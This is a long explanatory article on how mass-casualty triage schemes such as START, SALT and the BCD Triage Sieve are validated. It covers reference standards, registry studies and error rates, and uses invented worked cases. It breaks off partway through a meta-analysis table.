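# Validating decision procedures for rare disasters: the evidence on mass-casualty triage and its lessons for AI systems

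## What triage does in a disaster, and why no randomised trial has tested it

Mass-casualty triage means sorting injured people by priority when there are more of them than the responders on hand can treat. Ambulance crews do it after train crashes, bombings and earthquakes, usually by following a short fixed rule called a triage scheme. Researchers have been trying to validate these schemes for about forty years, but disasters are too rare to wait for, and nobody can ethically stage a real one. The same problem affects any procedure for rare disasters, including the AI systems that developers now build for them.

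*Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents* (Marcussen, Bräuner and colleagues, 2022) uses the World Health Organization's definition of a mass-casualty incident as an event that produces more patients at one time than local resources can manage with routine procedures. A coach crash with fifteen injured therefore counts in a valley with two ambulances, but may not in a big city.

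On an ordinary call, a paramedic does everything possible for one patient. When there are too many patients for the available resources, the goal becomes the best outcome for the greatest number, as Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues (2008) explain in *Mass Casualty Triage*. This can mean leaving a dying person to treat someone who is more likely to survive.

### START, step by step

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) is the triage scheme that appears most often in the research. Staff at Hoag Hospital and the fire department in Newport Beach, California, wrote it in 1983, and American responders still use it widely. Its four categories are immediate (red), delayed (yellow), minor (green), and dead or expectant (black). "Expectant" means alive but unlikely to survive with the care available. The responder works through five checks and stops at the first one that determines the patient's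 category.

1. Walking. The responder calls on everyone who can walk to go to a particular spot. Those who go are green.
2. Breathing. If a casualty is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. Still no breath means black. If breathing returns, the casualty is red.
3. Breathing rate. More than 30 breaths a minute means red.
4. Perfusion, which is whether blood is reaching the tissues. If there is no pulse at the wrist, or if colour takes more than two seconds to come back to a fingernail after a press (capillary refill), the casualty is red.
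5. Following commands. Someone who cannot do a simple thing on request, such as squeezing the responder's hand, is red. Anyone left over is yellow.

A responder can apply START correctly and still assign the wrong tag. Suppose a bus overturns. A man with a broken wrist walks to the kerb when the responder calls, so he gets a green tag. A woman is still not breathing after the responder opens her airway, so she gets a black tag and the responder moves on. A teenager with a broken ankle is breathing 34 times a minute and gets a red tag at the third check, but the fast breathing is mostly from fright and the tag is too urgent. The driver cannot stand, but he breathes 24 times a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the responder's hand, so he gets a yellow tag. That tag is not urgent enough, because he is also bleeding slowly into his abdomen, which none of the five checks can detect.

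Other schemes sort patients differently. A committee including Lerner and colleagues assembled SALT (sort, assess, life-saving interventions, treatment/transport) from parts of existing schemes. Responders using SALT ask people to walk and then to wave, give quick life-saving treatment before assigning any category, and keep a separate grey category for expectant patients. *A translational triage research development tool*, a comparison by Khorram-Manesh, Nordling and colleagues (2021), reports that the British Triage Sieve doesn't test whether patients can follow commands and relies on breathing rate plus capillary refill or heart rate. Ten Second Triage requires no measurements. Under NHS England's *Ten Second Triage tool*, the responder checks for walking, severe bleeding, talking, penetrating wounds and breathing, and treats bleeding and blocked airways along the way.

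That last scheme is meant for police officers and firefighters as much as paramedics. NHS England's *Major incident triage tools*, a letter to hospital and ambulance chiefs, says that responders with little or no clinical training can use it. According to the letter, these responders label a casualty "not breathing" and leave it to a health professional to determine whether the person is dead.

### Two ways to be wrong

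Over-triage means giving a patient a higher priority than they need, as happened to the frightened teenager, and under-triage means giving a lower one, as happened to the driver. An invented incident with 100 casualties, of whom 20 need immediate care, shows how researchers count these errors.

| | Truly immediate | Not immediate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red tag | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| Any other tag | 5 | 64 | 69 |
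| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients belonging in a category whom the scheme puts there, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients not belonging in the category whom the scheme keeps out, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Even at these rates, more than half of the red tags (16 of 31) go to people who could have waited, because such people outnumber the critical patients four to one.

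For the same reason, a published over-triage rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. Lerner and colleagues report a test of the Paediatric Triage Tape, a scheme for children, on 3,461 patients at a South African trauma unit. The tape had a specificity of 99% and an over-triage rate of 39%. Both figures can be right only if the 39% is a share of the children whom the tape flagged as urgent. As a share of all the children without severe injuries, the over-triage rate would be about 1%.

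START does not rank patients within a colour. If ten ambulances come for the 31 people with red tags and load them in no particular order, about five will take someone who could have waited, while critically injured people remain at the scene. Patients who could have waited will then also occupy surgeons and operating theatres. The harm from under-triage is harder to notice. The driver lies in the yellow area, looking fairly well, perhaps until surgery can no longer save him.

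Researchers disagree about how many deaths over-triage causes. Lerner and colleagues note that the surgeon Erik Frykberg found a nearly linear relation between over-triage and poor outcomes in the evidence he gathered. But Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong, in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, simulated a trauma system during a disaster and concluded that in most incidents the number of critical casualties relative to treatment capacity matters more than the accuracy of the sorting. Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues (2008), including Frykberg, replied that over-triage is associated with increased mortality, in an editorial with the same main title and the subtitle "The evidence says 'yes'".

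A correlation across disasters probably can't settle this, since an overwhelmed scene could easily cause both hasty sorting and more deaths. Some over-triage is also deliberate. *Triage Study Challenges Notions of Emergency Medical Response to Disaster*, NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital's account of the simulation, notes that American College of Surgeons guidelines accept a limited amount because it makes responders less likely to miss a critically injured person.

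### Why nobody has run the trial

A randomised controlled trial would address the question directly by assigning triage schemes at random, following the patients and counting the deaths. Marcussen and colleagues' second review, *Accuracy of triage systems for mass casualty incidents in live simulations* (2023), reports that no such trial exists for mass-casualty incidents, and both of the team's reviews describe such a trial as ethically and practically unfeasible.

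In *Management of mass casualty incidents*, an update of the German guideline, Suda, Franke and colleagues (2025) found ten randomised studies with some relevance to disasters. These compared ways of training responders, ways of calling in hospital staff, painkillers, airway devices and methods of washing off chemicals. None compared one triage scheme with another. Suda and colleagues think it "almost impossible" to meet the design requirements for such a trial, and expect many questions about triage to remain unanswered.

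A randomised trial of triage is difficult partly because a bleeding casualty cannot give consent, and any time a responder spends on the trial is time not spent treating patients. Triage also allocates care from a shared supply. If half the crews at a scene used START and the other half SALT, every red tag from one half would lengthen the wait for the other half's patients, making a comparison of the two groups hard to interpret. A trial would therefore need to randomise whole incidents, or whole ambulance services that then wait for an incident to happen.

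A randomised trial has compared triage methods in ordinary emergency departments, and its size gives an idea of the numbers such a trial needs. *The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm* (Hasselbalch, Plesner and colleagues, 2016) describes the comparison of two methods at two Danish hospitals. Each hospital used one method for some months and then swapped, because randomising individual patients would have slowed a busy department and nurses would probably have drifted towards the quicker method. About 4.2% of such patients die within 30 days, and the team calculated that it needed 39,820 patients to rule out a rise of half a percentage point in that rate. It recorded roughly 50,000 visits in eleven months. The follow-up paper, *The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm is non-inferior to a traditional triage algorithm*, reports that the new method was no worse than the old one by that standard.

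It would take about 400 disasters with a hundred casualties each to supply as many patients. The Danish figure doesn't apply exactly to disasters. Death is probably more common among disaster casualties, which lowers the number needed, but people hurt in one incident share the same crews and hospitals, which raises it. The Danish trial also included few patients with suspected major trauma, the kind a disaster tends to produce, because ambulances in the region take those patients to a different hospital.

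Researchers also cannot rerun a disaster with a different triage rule. The bus driver gets one tag, and if he dies, nobody learns whether he would have lived under SALT. The next crash will differ in its injuries, weather and distance from the nearest surgeon. Lerner and colleagues found plenty of reports of triage going well or badly at real events, but could not tell how much of the result was due to the scheme and how much to training, equipment or something else.

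Ethics explains only part of the gap in the evidence. *Triage systems for pre-hospital emergency medical services* (2013), a systematic review, would have accepted non-randomised controlled studies and interrupted time series, which follow an outcome through a change of policy. The reviewers assessed 120 articles in full and found none that could show whether triage outside hospital improves health. A service that switches triage schemes, as England's were due to do by the end of June 2024, can compare the years before and after without randomising anyone. But there are so few major incidents in any year that it might wait a long time to learn anything.

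### What researchers do instead, and what it could show

In place of trials, researchers apply a triage scheme to the records of people injured in ordinary times; Marcussen and colleagues found twelve such studies. They also build computer models, like the one Koghee, Van Utterbeeck and Dhondt (2018) used to simulate an airplane crash and see how decisions made before patients reach hospital affect deaths. They run exercises with actors, manikins or virtual patients. Occasionally they study a real event, such as a 2002 train crash in California, and compare the triage tags with the patients' outcomes.

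A study of any of these kinds might support one or more of four claims about a scheme:

- Adherence: the people at the scene apply the scheme as written.
- Agreement: the categories they assign match a reference standard, which is whatever the study treats as the correct category.
- Benefit: patients do better with the scheme than they would have done without it.
- Transportability: a result from one population or setting holds in another.

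Evidence that triage is fast and accurate is easily mistaken for evidence that it saves lives. NHS England expects "significant survival benefits" from letting all responders sort and treat casualties together. The field testing its letter describes covered speed, accuracy and prompt treatment, which are useful to know about, but not survival.

The overturned bus shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Adherence there was perfect, at four tags out of four, but agreement was only two out of four. If a better scheme led the responder to notice the driver's bleeding and recognise the teenager's panic, all the tags would be right and agreement would be perfect too. But suppose there were thirty casualties and sixteen ambulances standing by. (Lerner and colleagues contrast sixteen ambulances with four for thirty victims.) If that were enough for everyone who needed a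 surgeon to reach one in time, whatever the order of loading, the scheme would save no lives despite its perfect agreement.

With only four ambulances at the bus crash, the order matters. The driver goes first, and he lives when he would otherwise have died. The following month a gunman attacks a shopping centre, and the same crews use the same scheme, but it does not bring the same benefit because it takes half a minute per person. Park, Vassallo and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Ten Second Triage Tool* that people with severe external bleeding are unlikely to survive unless someone controls it within the first few minutes. Some of the victims bleed to death while the crews are still counting breaths further up the hall.

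The four claims also don't strictly depend on one another. A crude scheme that gets many tags wrong might still save lives if it leads responders to apply tourniquets sooner, which is roughly the assumption behind Ten Second Triage. Adherence can also be the first to fail. *Mass Casualty Trauma Triage*, a paper for American ambulance services, warns that the textbook process may not be feasible in a mass shooting or similar attack, where the threat continues and the injuries are time-critical.

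The claim that triage evidence carries over to disasters deserves the most suspicion, because so much of that evidence comes from everyday trauma. *Sudden-Onset Disaster Mass-Casualty Incident Response* (2023) describes the circumstances of daily practice as totally different from those of a mass-casualty incident. The injuries differ too. *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* reports severe injuries in close to 29% of terrorist blast victims, compared with 10% of other trauma patients.

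START's measured sensitivity has varied widely between studies. Lerner and colleagues report that it was 85% in 1,144 trauma patients whom Garner and colleagues sorted retrospectively. It was 38.7% in 3,645 patients at a military emergency department, according to figures tabulated by Suda and colleagues. The Triage Sieve and CareFlight, an Australian scheme, also did much worse in the military patients, so the drop is not unique to START. Some of it presumably reflects different wounds. But the studies also used different lists of treatments to decide who had truly needed immediate care, and a longer list can lower a scheme's sensitivity even if the patients are the same.

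## What counts as the correct category for a patient

Besides lists of treatments, researchers use deaths, intensive care stays, scores for injuries or vital signs, and definitions that expert panels have voted on to decide who needed immediate care. The same patient's category often differs between these standards, so a triage scheme can look accurate under one and poor under another.

In an invented case, a stand collapses at a county fair and a beam takes off a woman's leg below the knee. A police officer stops the bleeding with a tourniquet. When the ambulance crew reaches her, she can't get up, but she breathes 22 times a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and a systolic blood pressure of 112, and squeezes the paramedic's hand. She is yellow under both START and SALT, in SALT's case because her bleeding is under control and her injury is clearly not minor. Three hours after she arrives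 at hospital, surgeons clean and close the stump. She needs no blood, ventilator or intensive care, and she goes home nine days later. Was yellow the right tag?

### One patient under each standard

The Injury Severity Score (ISS) measures how badly someone is hurt. A coder grades each injury on a six-point scale, takes the worst grade in each of six body regions, and adds the squares of the three highest. Three grades of 5 give the maximum of 75. Most studies count a score of 16 or more as severe. If the coder grades the woman's amputation a 3, she scores 9, but a grade of 4 gives her a 16 and makes her a severe case.

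*The Injury Severity Score Development and Potential Usefulness*, which presented the score, reports that it correlates well with survival. But severity is not urgency. Someone with a broken jaw and a blocked airway can have a low score and minutes to live. Wallis, Carley and Hodgetts (2006), in *A procedure based alternative to the injury severity score*, call the ISS "of little relevance in a major incident" for this reason. Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009), in *Does START triage work?*, also rejected it, because they could not say what a patient with a score of 16 needs that a patient with 15 does not. (Nobody can actually score 15, since no three squares add up to it, but the objection works just as well with 14.)

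The Revised Trauma Score instead uses vital signs, giving a total of up to 12 points for consciousness, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* (Tiyawat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it under the name Sort, with 12 points meaning minimal, 11 delayed, 1 to 10 immediate, and 0 dead. Because the score doesn't include the injuries themselves, the woman gets all 12 points and falls in the minimal category, the same as a man with a sprained wrist.

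Lists of treatments come closer to what a triage officer wants to know. The best-known one goes back to a 1990 paper by Baxt and Upenieks on the imperfect match between the ISS and the resources that injured people need. Kahn and colleagues used a modified version of these Baxt criteria, with six items:

- a needle or tube to decompress the chest
- intravenous fluids for a systolic pressure below 90 or a missing pulse at the wrist
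- a blood transfusion
- assisted ventilation or an airway procedure
- invasive monitoring of the brain or spinal cord, with a scan or other evidence of raised pressure in the skull
- an operation with positive findings, leaving out orthopaedic surgery other than stabilising the pelvis

A patient who received any of these at the scene or within six hours of reaching hospital counted as red. The rest were yellow if they stayed in hospital for at least 24 hours, and otherwise green. By this standard the woman is yellow, assuming that closing the stump counts as orthopaedic surgery, but she would have been red if she had been given one bag of blood.

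Some lists of life-saving interventions are longer. In *Major incident triage*, Vassallo, Smith and colleagues (2016) asked 24 experts from Britain and South Africa about 50 possible interventions, 32 of which reached the required 70% agreement. If a study's list includes tourniquets, the woman's correct category is red.

Other studies combine treatments with outcomes. *Priority accuracy by dispatch centers and Emergency Medical Services professionals* counted patients as needing specialised care if they went to intensive care from the emergency department, had an emergency intervention within 24 hours, died within 24 hours, or had a breathing tube before reaching hospital. The time limits vary widely between studies. *Evaluating age-based vital sign cutoffs for pediatric trauma* counted surgery only if it started within 90 minutes of arrival. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, an English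 study published in 2026, allowed eight hours for emergency surgery in one of its secondary standards. The woman's operation, at three hours, would meet the eight-hour limit but not the 90-minute one.

*A Consensus-based Gold Standard for the Evaluation of Mass Casualty Triage Systems* (2014) sets out the standard that most directly addresses disasters. Lerner and colleagues recruited 13 experts, interviewed six of them to collect possible criteria, then ran three rounds of voting and edited the criteria until at least 80% agreed. *Triage in major incidents* (Xu, Malik and colleagues, 2023) reprints the definitions. A patient counts as immediate if any of eight events occurs, most of them with a time limit. These include surgery to control bleeding in the head, neck or torso within four hours of arrival, a chest tube within two hours, and arrival with uncontrolled haemorrhage. Patients are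 minor if they went home from the emergency department after very little treatment, and delayed if they fit none of the other definitions.

The woman therefore counts as delayed. Her bleeding was under control when she arrived, and the only limb surgery the panel counts is surgery to save a limb. If the tourniquet had slipped in the ambulance, she would have counted as immediate.

Some researchers define the categories themselves, as they usually must in exercises, where they invent the patients. Bhalla, Frey and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment*, defined categories for real patients. Patients were red if they had surgery, a transfusion, a chest tube or an angiographic procedure within 12 hours of arrival, so the woman who had surgery at three hours is red. They were yellow if the intervention came later,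 and green if they left without any intervention beyond something like a splint or stitches. They were black if they died within 48 hours or left hospital with very severe brain damage.

| Standard | Her correct category | Verdict on the yellow tag | What would change her category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS of 16 or more | Not severe | Right not to be red | Coder grades the amputation 4 |
| Revised Trauma Score (Sort) | Minimal | Too urgent | Systolic pressure of 85 |
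| Modified Baxt criteria plus 24-hour stay | Delayed | Right | One transfusion |
| A treatment list with tourniquets | Immediate | Not urgent enough | No tourniquet or other listed treatment |
| Lerner consensus criteria | Delayed | Right | Arrival with uncontrolled bleeding |
| Bhalla and colleagues' categories | Immediate | Not urgent enough | Surgery after 12 hours |

Most of the changes in the last column have little to do with how urgently she needed help at the fairground. For example, her category could change from red to yellow because the operating theatre was busy.

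### How the standard changes the result

Tiyawat and colleagues applied three standards to the same patients. They used the records of 3,097 adults in a Milwaukee hospital's trauma registry from 2018 to 2020 to work out what tag each would have received under SALT and under META, a Spanish scheme for identifying patients who need an early surgical assessment. They scored those tags against Sort, the Lerner criteria and the ISS.

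Under Sort, 10.2% of the patients were truly immediate, 7.5% delayed and 82.0% minimal. Under the Lerner criteria, 14.8% of the same patients were immediate, 83.8% delayed and 0.7% minimal. Most patients moved from minimal to delayed because Sort classifies a patient with normal vital signs as minimal, while the Lerner panel made "delayed" the category for every patient who fit no other category.

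| | META | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for immediate, against Sort | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Sensitivity for immediate, against Lerner | 77.1% | 68.6% |
| Specificity for immediate, against Sort | 60.8% | 72.7% |
| Specificity for immediate, against Lerner | 61.1% | 71.8% |
| Sensitivity for delayed, against Sort | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| Sensitivity for delayed, against Lerner | 61.4% | 72.2% |

The reference standard determines which scheme is better at finding immediate patients. SALT identifies roughly 11 more out of 316 than META when judged against Sort, but META identifies about 39 more out of 458 when judged against the Lerner criteria. This sensitivity matters most for under-triage, so a service that cared most about missing critical patients would choose a different scheme under each standard. SALT's specificity is higher on both.

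The most likely explanation is that the schemes overlap with the standards used to judge them. SALT's questions about commands, pulse and breathing measure much the same things as Sort's points, so the two should agree. META has a surgical criterion that SALT lacks, and several of the Lerner criteria are operations. Tiyawat and colleagues also suspect that the schemes' different decision rules explain some of the results.

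SALT identified only about three of the 232 patients whom Sort classed as delayed, a sensitivity of 1.3%. However, the registry held only patients who had set off a trauma alert, so neither scheme put anyone in the minimal category, and both disagreed with Sort on all of its roughly 2,500 minimal patients. The third standard, the ISS, did little to settle the matter, since both schemes correlated only weakly with it, at 0.304 for SALT and 0.222 for META.

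All of these figures come from adapted versions of the schemes and the Lerner criteria, because the registry lacked some of the information needed to apply them as written. The investigators substituted other data for certain clinical judgements and dropped some of the Lerner criteria.

Bhalla and colleagues' study is much smaller and its results look much worse. They took the first 100 complete charts of 2013 at a trauma centre in Akron, Ohio. Two researchers assigned START and SALT categories from the ambulance and triage notes, and a third settled disagreements. By the team's own outcome categories, 60 patients were green, 5 yellow, 29 red and 6 black. START's category matched the outcome category for 55 patients and SALT's for 65. Seven of the ten extra matches were green patients. Of the 29 patients with red outcomes, four were red under START and six under SALT.

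A sensitivity of 4 in 29, or 14%, is far below the 85% that *Comparative analysis of multiple-casualty incident triage algorithms* (Garner, Lee and colleagues, 2001) found for the same scheme. The patients differed, and with only 29 of them the 95% interval runs from 4% to 32%, but the definition of red probably explains much of the gap. It included anyone who had surgery within 12 hours, even if the surgery was orthopaedic. A man whose broken ankle is operated on after ten hours therefore counts as red, although no responder should tag him that way.

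The study's overall specificities, 85% for START and 88% for SALT, follow from the match rates and add no information. Each of the 100 patients has one correct category and three incorrect ones, so there are 300 incorrect categories to avoid, and overall specificity is the share avoided. Each wrong tag assigns one of them, so START's 45 errors leave 255 of 300 avoided, or 85%.

Standards for children also conflict. In *Comparison of Outcome Tools Used to Test Mass-Casualty Algorithms*, Donofrio, Shaban and colleagues (2021) compared several of them against one called the Criteria Outcomes Tool, using data on 247 injured children under 14. Agreement was complete for black, where the outcome was death. For red, the best match was survival after meeting the modified Baxt criteria, with only 65% agreement. For yellow, agreement ranged from 47% to 53%.

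Triage systems for everyday use have the same problem. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, a review of 33 of them, found studies that used hospital admission, intensive care, death, expert opinion or cost as the standard. It could not compare several of these standards across studies because their definitions varied.

### Does treatment received show treatment needed?

Most of the standards with a claim to measure urgency rest on the same inference. Researchers look up what a patient received and conclude what the patient needed. *Major incident triage and the implementation of a new triage tool*, for instance, defined top-priority patients as those who had received at least one intervention from an expert list. The inference needs roughly four premises:

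1. Hospitals gave the treatment to everyone who needed it.
2. They gave it to nobody who didn't.
3. The time of treatment reflects how urgent it was, rather than queues, staffing or distance.
4. What patients needed in hospital is what they already needed when the responder sorted them.

The first premise fails for a patient who is never offered treatment. Suppose a man has a bleed pressing on his brain, and the only hospital within reach has no surgeon who can open a skull. He breathes for himself and survives with lasting damage. Under the Lerner criteria he had no qualifying treatment, so his correct category is delayed, and a responder who correctly saw the danger and tagged him red is counted as having over-triaged him. Other untreated patients are missing from the data. The national trauma registry for England and Wales, which Xu and colleagues used, leaves out people who died before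 reaching hospital.

A drunk man with a bump on his head might get a breathing tube before a helicopter flight because inserting one in the air would be difficult. His scan is clear, and he wakes up the next morning with a headache. Under the Lerner criteria, he is still immediate because he had an airway procedure before reaching hospital, so a yellow tag counts as under-triage. Xu and colleagues note that their registry doesn't record the reason for airway procedures, so a researcher using it can't distinguish this man from one who was suffocating.

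That could affect many patients. *Paediatric major incident triage* (Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues, 2021) applied the Lerner criteria to 4,962 injured children, and advanced airway procedures were by far the most common reason a child counted as top priority. The modified Baxt criteria partly avoid counting treatment given as a precaution, because they include an operation only if it had positive findings, but they have no such condition for breathing tubes.

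The bus driver from the previous section is a harder case. He was bleeding into his abdomen, got a yellow tag and waited. Suppose he arrives late, the hospital also misses the bleeding, and his heart stops six hours after arrival and he dies. The Lerner time limit for a cardiac arrest is four hours, so he counts as delayed and the yellow tag as correct, even though the responders and the hospital both missed the bleeding. Under a composite that includes death within 24 hours, he needed urgent care and the tag was wrong. Under Bhalla and colleagues' categories, his correct tag was black because he died within 48 hours. Black is the tag for people responders leave until last.

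Their error counts add up only if black ranks above red as the most severe category. Tagging the driver red would then count as under-triage, even though red was the only tag that might have saved him.

The fourth premise fails whenever treatment at the scene works. If no police officer had been at the fair, the crew would have found the woman bleeding heavily, and a red tag and a quick tourniquet would have been right. She would still have arrived with her bleeding under control, and the Lerner criteria would still classify her as delayed.

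Defenders of treatment-based standards can reasonably reply that registry patients mostly arrive one at a time at well-equipped hospitals, so few go untreated because someone else was treated first. Bhalla and colleagues describe the blood bank, radiology and laboratory as already on alert when trauma patients arrived. Inferring what patients needed from the treatment they received is therefore probably safer in a registry than after a disaster. In a disaster, the tag helps determine who gets surgery within four hours, so a patient whom responders wrongly gave low priority may miss the time limit and appear to have been tagged correctly.

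A second reply is that the standards pick out sicker people. In Malik and colleagues' study, 60.2% of the children who met the Lerner criteria for top priority needed intensive care, compared with 8.5% of the next group. This is evidence that the criteria aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that earlier treatment would have helped those children more than the others.

Consensus definitions make studies easier to compare. If every study uses the same list and time limits, a difference between two schemes can't come from a difference in definitions. Voting also keeps any one team from writing a standard that suits its own scheme. Wallis, Carley and Hodgetts asked 16 experts to consider 39 statements linking clinical interventions to triage priority, and the experts reached consensus on 29. But agreement on which treatments matter doesn't identify the patients who should have had one and didn't.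 Several panels have also now produced different lists, so definitions can still differ between studies.

A consensus definition can also be based on which patients would benefit from care. The British panel in *Injured patients who would benefit from expedited major trauma centre care* set out to define that group, and its standard includes particular injuries and patient attributes as well as critical interventions. A patient with a qualifying injury counts even if nobody treated it, which answers much of the first objection. Unfortunately for disaster research, the panel excluded major incidents because treatment priorities may differ there.

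### Why "expectant" depends on the other patients

Those priorities differ most for expectant patients. The SALT flowchart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage* separates immediate from expectant patients with the question "Likely to survive given current resources?" The answer depends partly on the resources available, so it can't be determined by examining the patient alone.

Suppose one surgical team is free for the next four hours, and five patients will die without surgery. Operating on one of them, a man with wounds to the chest and abdomen, would take all four hours and give him a 50% chance of living. Operating on the other four would take an hour each and give each an 80% chance. Operating on the man saves half a life on average, and operating on the others saves 3.2, so his correct category is expectant. If a helicopter takes the other four to another hospital, his correct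 category becomes immediate, even though his wounds and blood pressure haven't changed.

*Hospital trauma care in multiple-casualty incidents* (2001) argues that a hospital's realistic capacity to admit severely injured patients is limited mainly by the number of trauma teams it can recruit. That capacity also changes by the hour, and the experts in *Sudden-Onset Disaster Mass-Casualty Incident Response* want patients sorted continuously as staff and supplies arrive, rather than assigned a fixed category.

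The Lerner panel avoided the difficulty by using a fixed list. It includes full-thickness burns over more than 90% of the body (80% from the age of 50), certain head injuries with gasping breaths or little or no purposeful movement, and bleeding that stopped the heart before transport. Xu and colleagues describe these as injuries incompatible with life. The list works for people who would probably die in any hospital on any day, but it leaves out the man with the chest wounds, who is the sort of patient for whom a triage officer needs the expectant category. Under these criteria, 0.5% of patients in the Milwaukee registry, or about 15 people, were expectant.

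Malik and colleagues left SALT out of their comparison of 11 schemes partly because they could not apply its question about current resources to old records. Kahn and colleagues concluded that a better standard would have to consider the use and availability of resources as well as each patient's condition and outcome. Such a standard would score how resources were allocated across a whole incident, and experts might still disagree about the best allocation. The American defence research agency DARPA chose cases with this kind of disagreement for In the Moment, its programme on AI decision-makers. A trauma registry can't supply the missing information because it describes individual patients but not who else was waiting for care at the time.

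## Applying triage rules to the records of past trauma patients

Researchers can still use a trauma registry to answer the narrower question of whether a scheme would have given red tags to the patients who turned out to need urgent treatment. Hospitals record injured patients in these databases in ordinary times, so a team can apply ten schemes to the same 100,000 patient records without waiting for a disaster. The method has five steps.

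1. Choose the patients, such as all adults in a national registry over ten years, and drop those whose records lack the vital signs that the schemes use.
2. Turn each scheme into computer code, replacing any check that the records can't answer with something they do contain.
3. Run the code on each patient's first recorded vital signs to see whether the scheme would have assigned a red tag.
4. Look up what happened in hospital and assign the correct category under a reference standard, usually a list of treatments with a time limit.
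5. Count the matches and errors, and work out sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose a motorcyclist's record gives 26 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 86 and a note that he followed commands. Nobody wrote down whether he had a pulse at the wrist, so the code that applies START infers from the low pressure that he didn't, and tags him red. Surgeons removed his bleeding spleen two hours after he reached hospital, so he counts as immediate under the Lerner criteria. The red tag is therefore scored as correct, although no responder triaged him.

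### The largest comparisons

*Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* describes Garner and colleagues' patients as Australians injured in traffic, industry, sport and similar ways. Judged against a modified list of Baxt's treatments, START had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 86% in Garner's study. CareFlight, which checks little more than whether patients can walk, follow commands and have a pulse at the wrist, found nearly as many of the critical patients (82%). Its specificity was 96%, so it gave wrong red tags less than a third as often as START. The Triage Sieve found only 45% of the critical patients.

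In *Head-to-head comparison of disaster triage methods in pediatric, adult, and geriatric patients*, Cross and Cicero (2013) tested how well each scheme predicted death among far more people, 530,695 from a US registry. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a more urgent tag than a randomly chosen survivor, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. START, CareFlight and the New York fire department's scheme all scored 0.85, according to a table by Suda and colleagues. In a follow-up on the same patients, moving green-tagged patients over 75 to yellow raised START's score from 0.846 to 0.858.

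With half a million patients, even that small a gain is statistically clear, but a large sample doesn't make death a better standard for judging triage. If a red tag gets a bleeding man to surgery in time and he survives, the scheme's score falls even though the tag was correct.

Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues (2021), in *The BCD Triage Sieve outperforms all existing major incident triage tools*, tested ten schemes on 195,709 adults from the trauma registry for England and Wales. Of these patients, 11.3% met the Lerner criteria for immediate priority. The BCD Triage Sieve is a British army scheme named after the Battlefield Casualty Drills. The table also includes the NARU Triage Sieve, which British ambulance services were using at the time, and the Modified Physiological Triage Tool (MPTT), a newer scheme based on breathing rate, heart rate and consciousness.

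| Scheme | Sensitivity, ages 16–64 | Specificity, ages 16–64 | Share of red tags that were wrong, ages 16–64 | Sensitivity, ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCD Triage Sieve | 70.4% | 65.6% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| Modified START | 57.2% | 89.0% | 48.9% | 48.6% |
| START | 53.7% | 90.9% | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| MPTT | 49.9% | 59.1% | 80.4% | 45.4% |
| NARU Triage Sieve | 44.9% | 88.4% | 56.4% | 33.2% |
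| CareFlight | 43.3% | 92.8% | 45.2% | 33.5% |

Malik and colleagues recommended that Britain replace the NARU sieve with the BCD sieve. Their figures imply that about 167 in every 1,000 of the younger adults belonged in the immediate category. Among those 1,000, the switch would identify about 43 more of the immediate patients and give about 190 more people a red tag they didn't need. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances and surgeons are available, which can't be learned from the registry. Modified START had the best AUC for finding immediate patients, at 0.731 against 0.680 for the BCD sieve, so the recommendation rests on a judgement that missing a critical patient is much worse than over-triage.

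Malik (2024) writes in *Determining the optimal method of triage for the UK major incident setting* that the study's registry results directly informed national policy. Britain dropped its older schemes, and the recommended replacement for health service responders is a civilian adaptation of the BCD sieve.

### Why one scheme did worse than a coin toss

Malik and colleagues also tested how well the schemes predicted death. Among adults under 65, the MPTT had an AUC of 0.46, below chance. For a scheme that only separates red from not red, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. These were 34.2% and 57.4%, so the code gave red tags to 34% of the patients who died and 43% of those who lived.

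The paper doesn't explain this, but its description of the schemes suggests an answer. The BCD sieve makes a patient red for a breathing rate below 12 or above 23, a heart rate above 100, or no response to voice, which the team took to mean a score below 12 on the Glasgow Coma Scale (a 3-to-15 scale of consciousness). The MPTT's limits are all at least as easy to cross: a breathing rate below 12 or at least 22, a heart rate of at least 100, or a coma score below 14. Any patient these checks make red under the BCD sieve should also be red under the MPTT, yet the BCD sieve caught 85.2% of the deaths.

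The breathing check is therefore the likely cause. The team treated every patient who had an advanced airway procedure at the scene, such as a breathing tube, as unable to breathe. Eight of the ten schemes include a step for opening the airway, after which a casualty can be red. The paper lists no such step for the MPTT or the closely related MPTT-24, the two schemes that scored below 0.5. If the code classed non-breathing patients as dead under these two schemes, it would have recorded many of the most badly injured people as "not red". The 0.46 would then mostly reflect how the code handled breathing tubes, rather than how the MPTT would perform when used by responders.

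### Pooling twelve studies

For their 2022 meta-analysis, Marcussen and colleagues found 12 registry studies covering 15 triage schemes, four of which had enough data to pool. Because the studies differed so much, the team compared two schemes at a time, using only studies that had tested both on the same patients.

| Comparison | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
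| START / Triage Sieve | 5 | 57.8% / 34.8% | 93.6% / 96.1% | 19.9 / 13.2 |
| CareFlight / Triage Sieve | 5 | 53.9% / 34.7% | 95.3% / 96.0% | 23.7 / 12.8 |
| Military Sieve / Triage Sieve | 5 | 51.9% / 35.2% | 88.3% / 94.0% | 8.1 / 8.6* |
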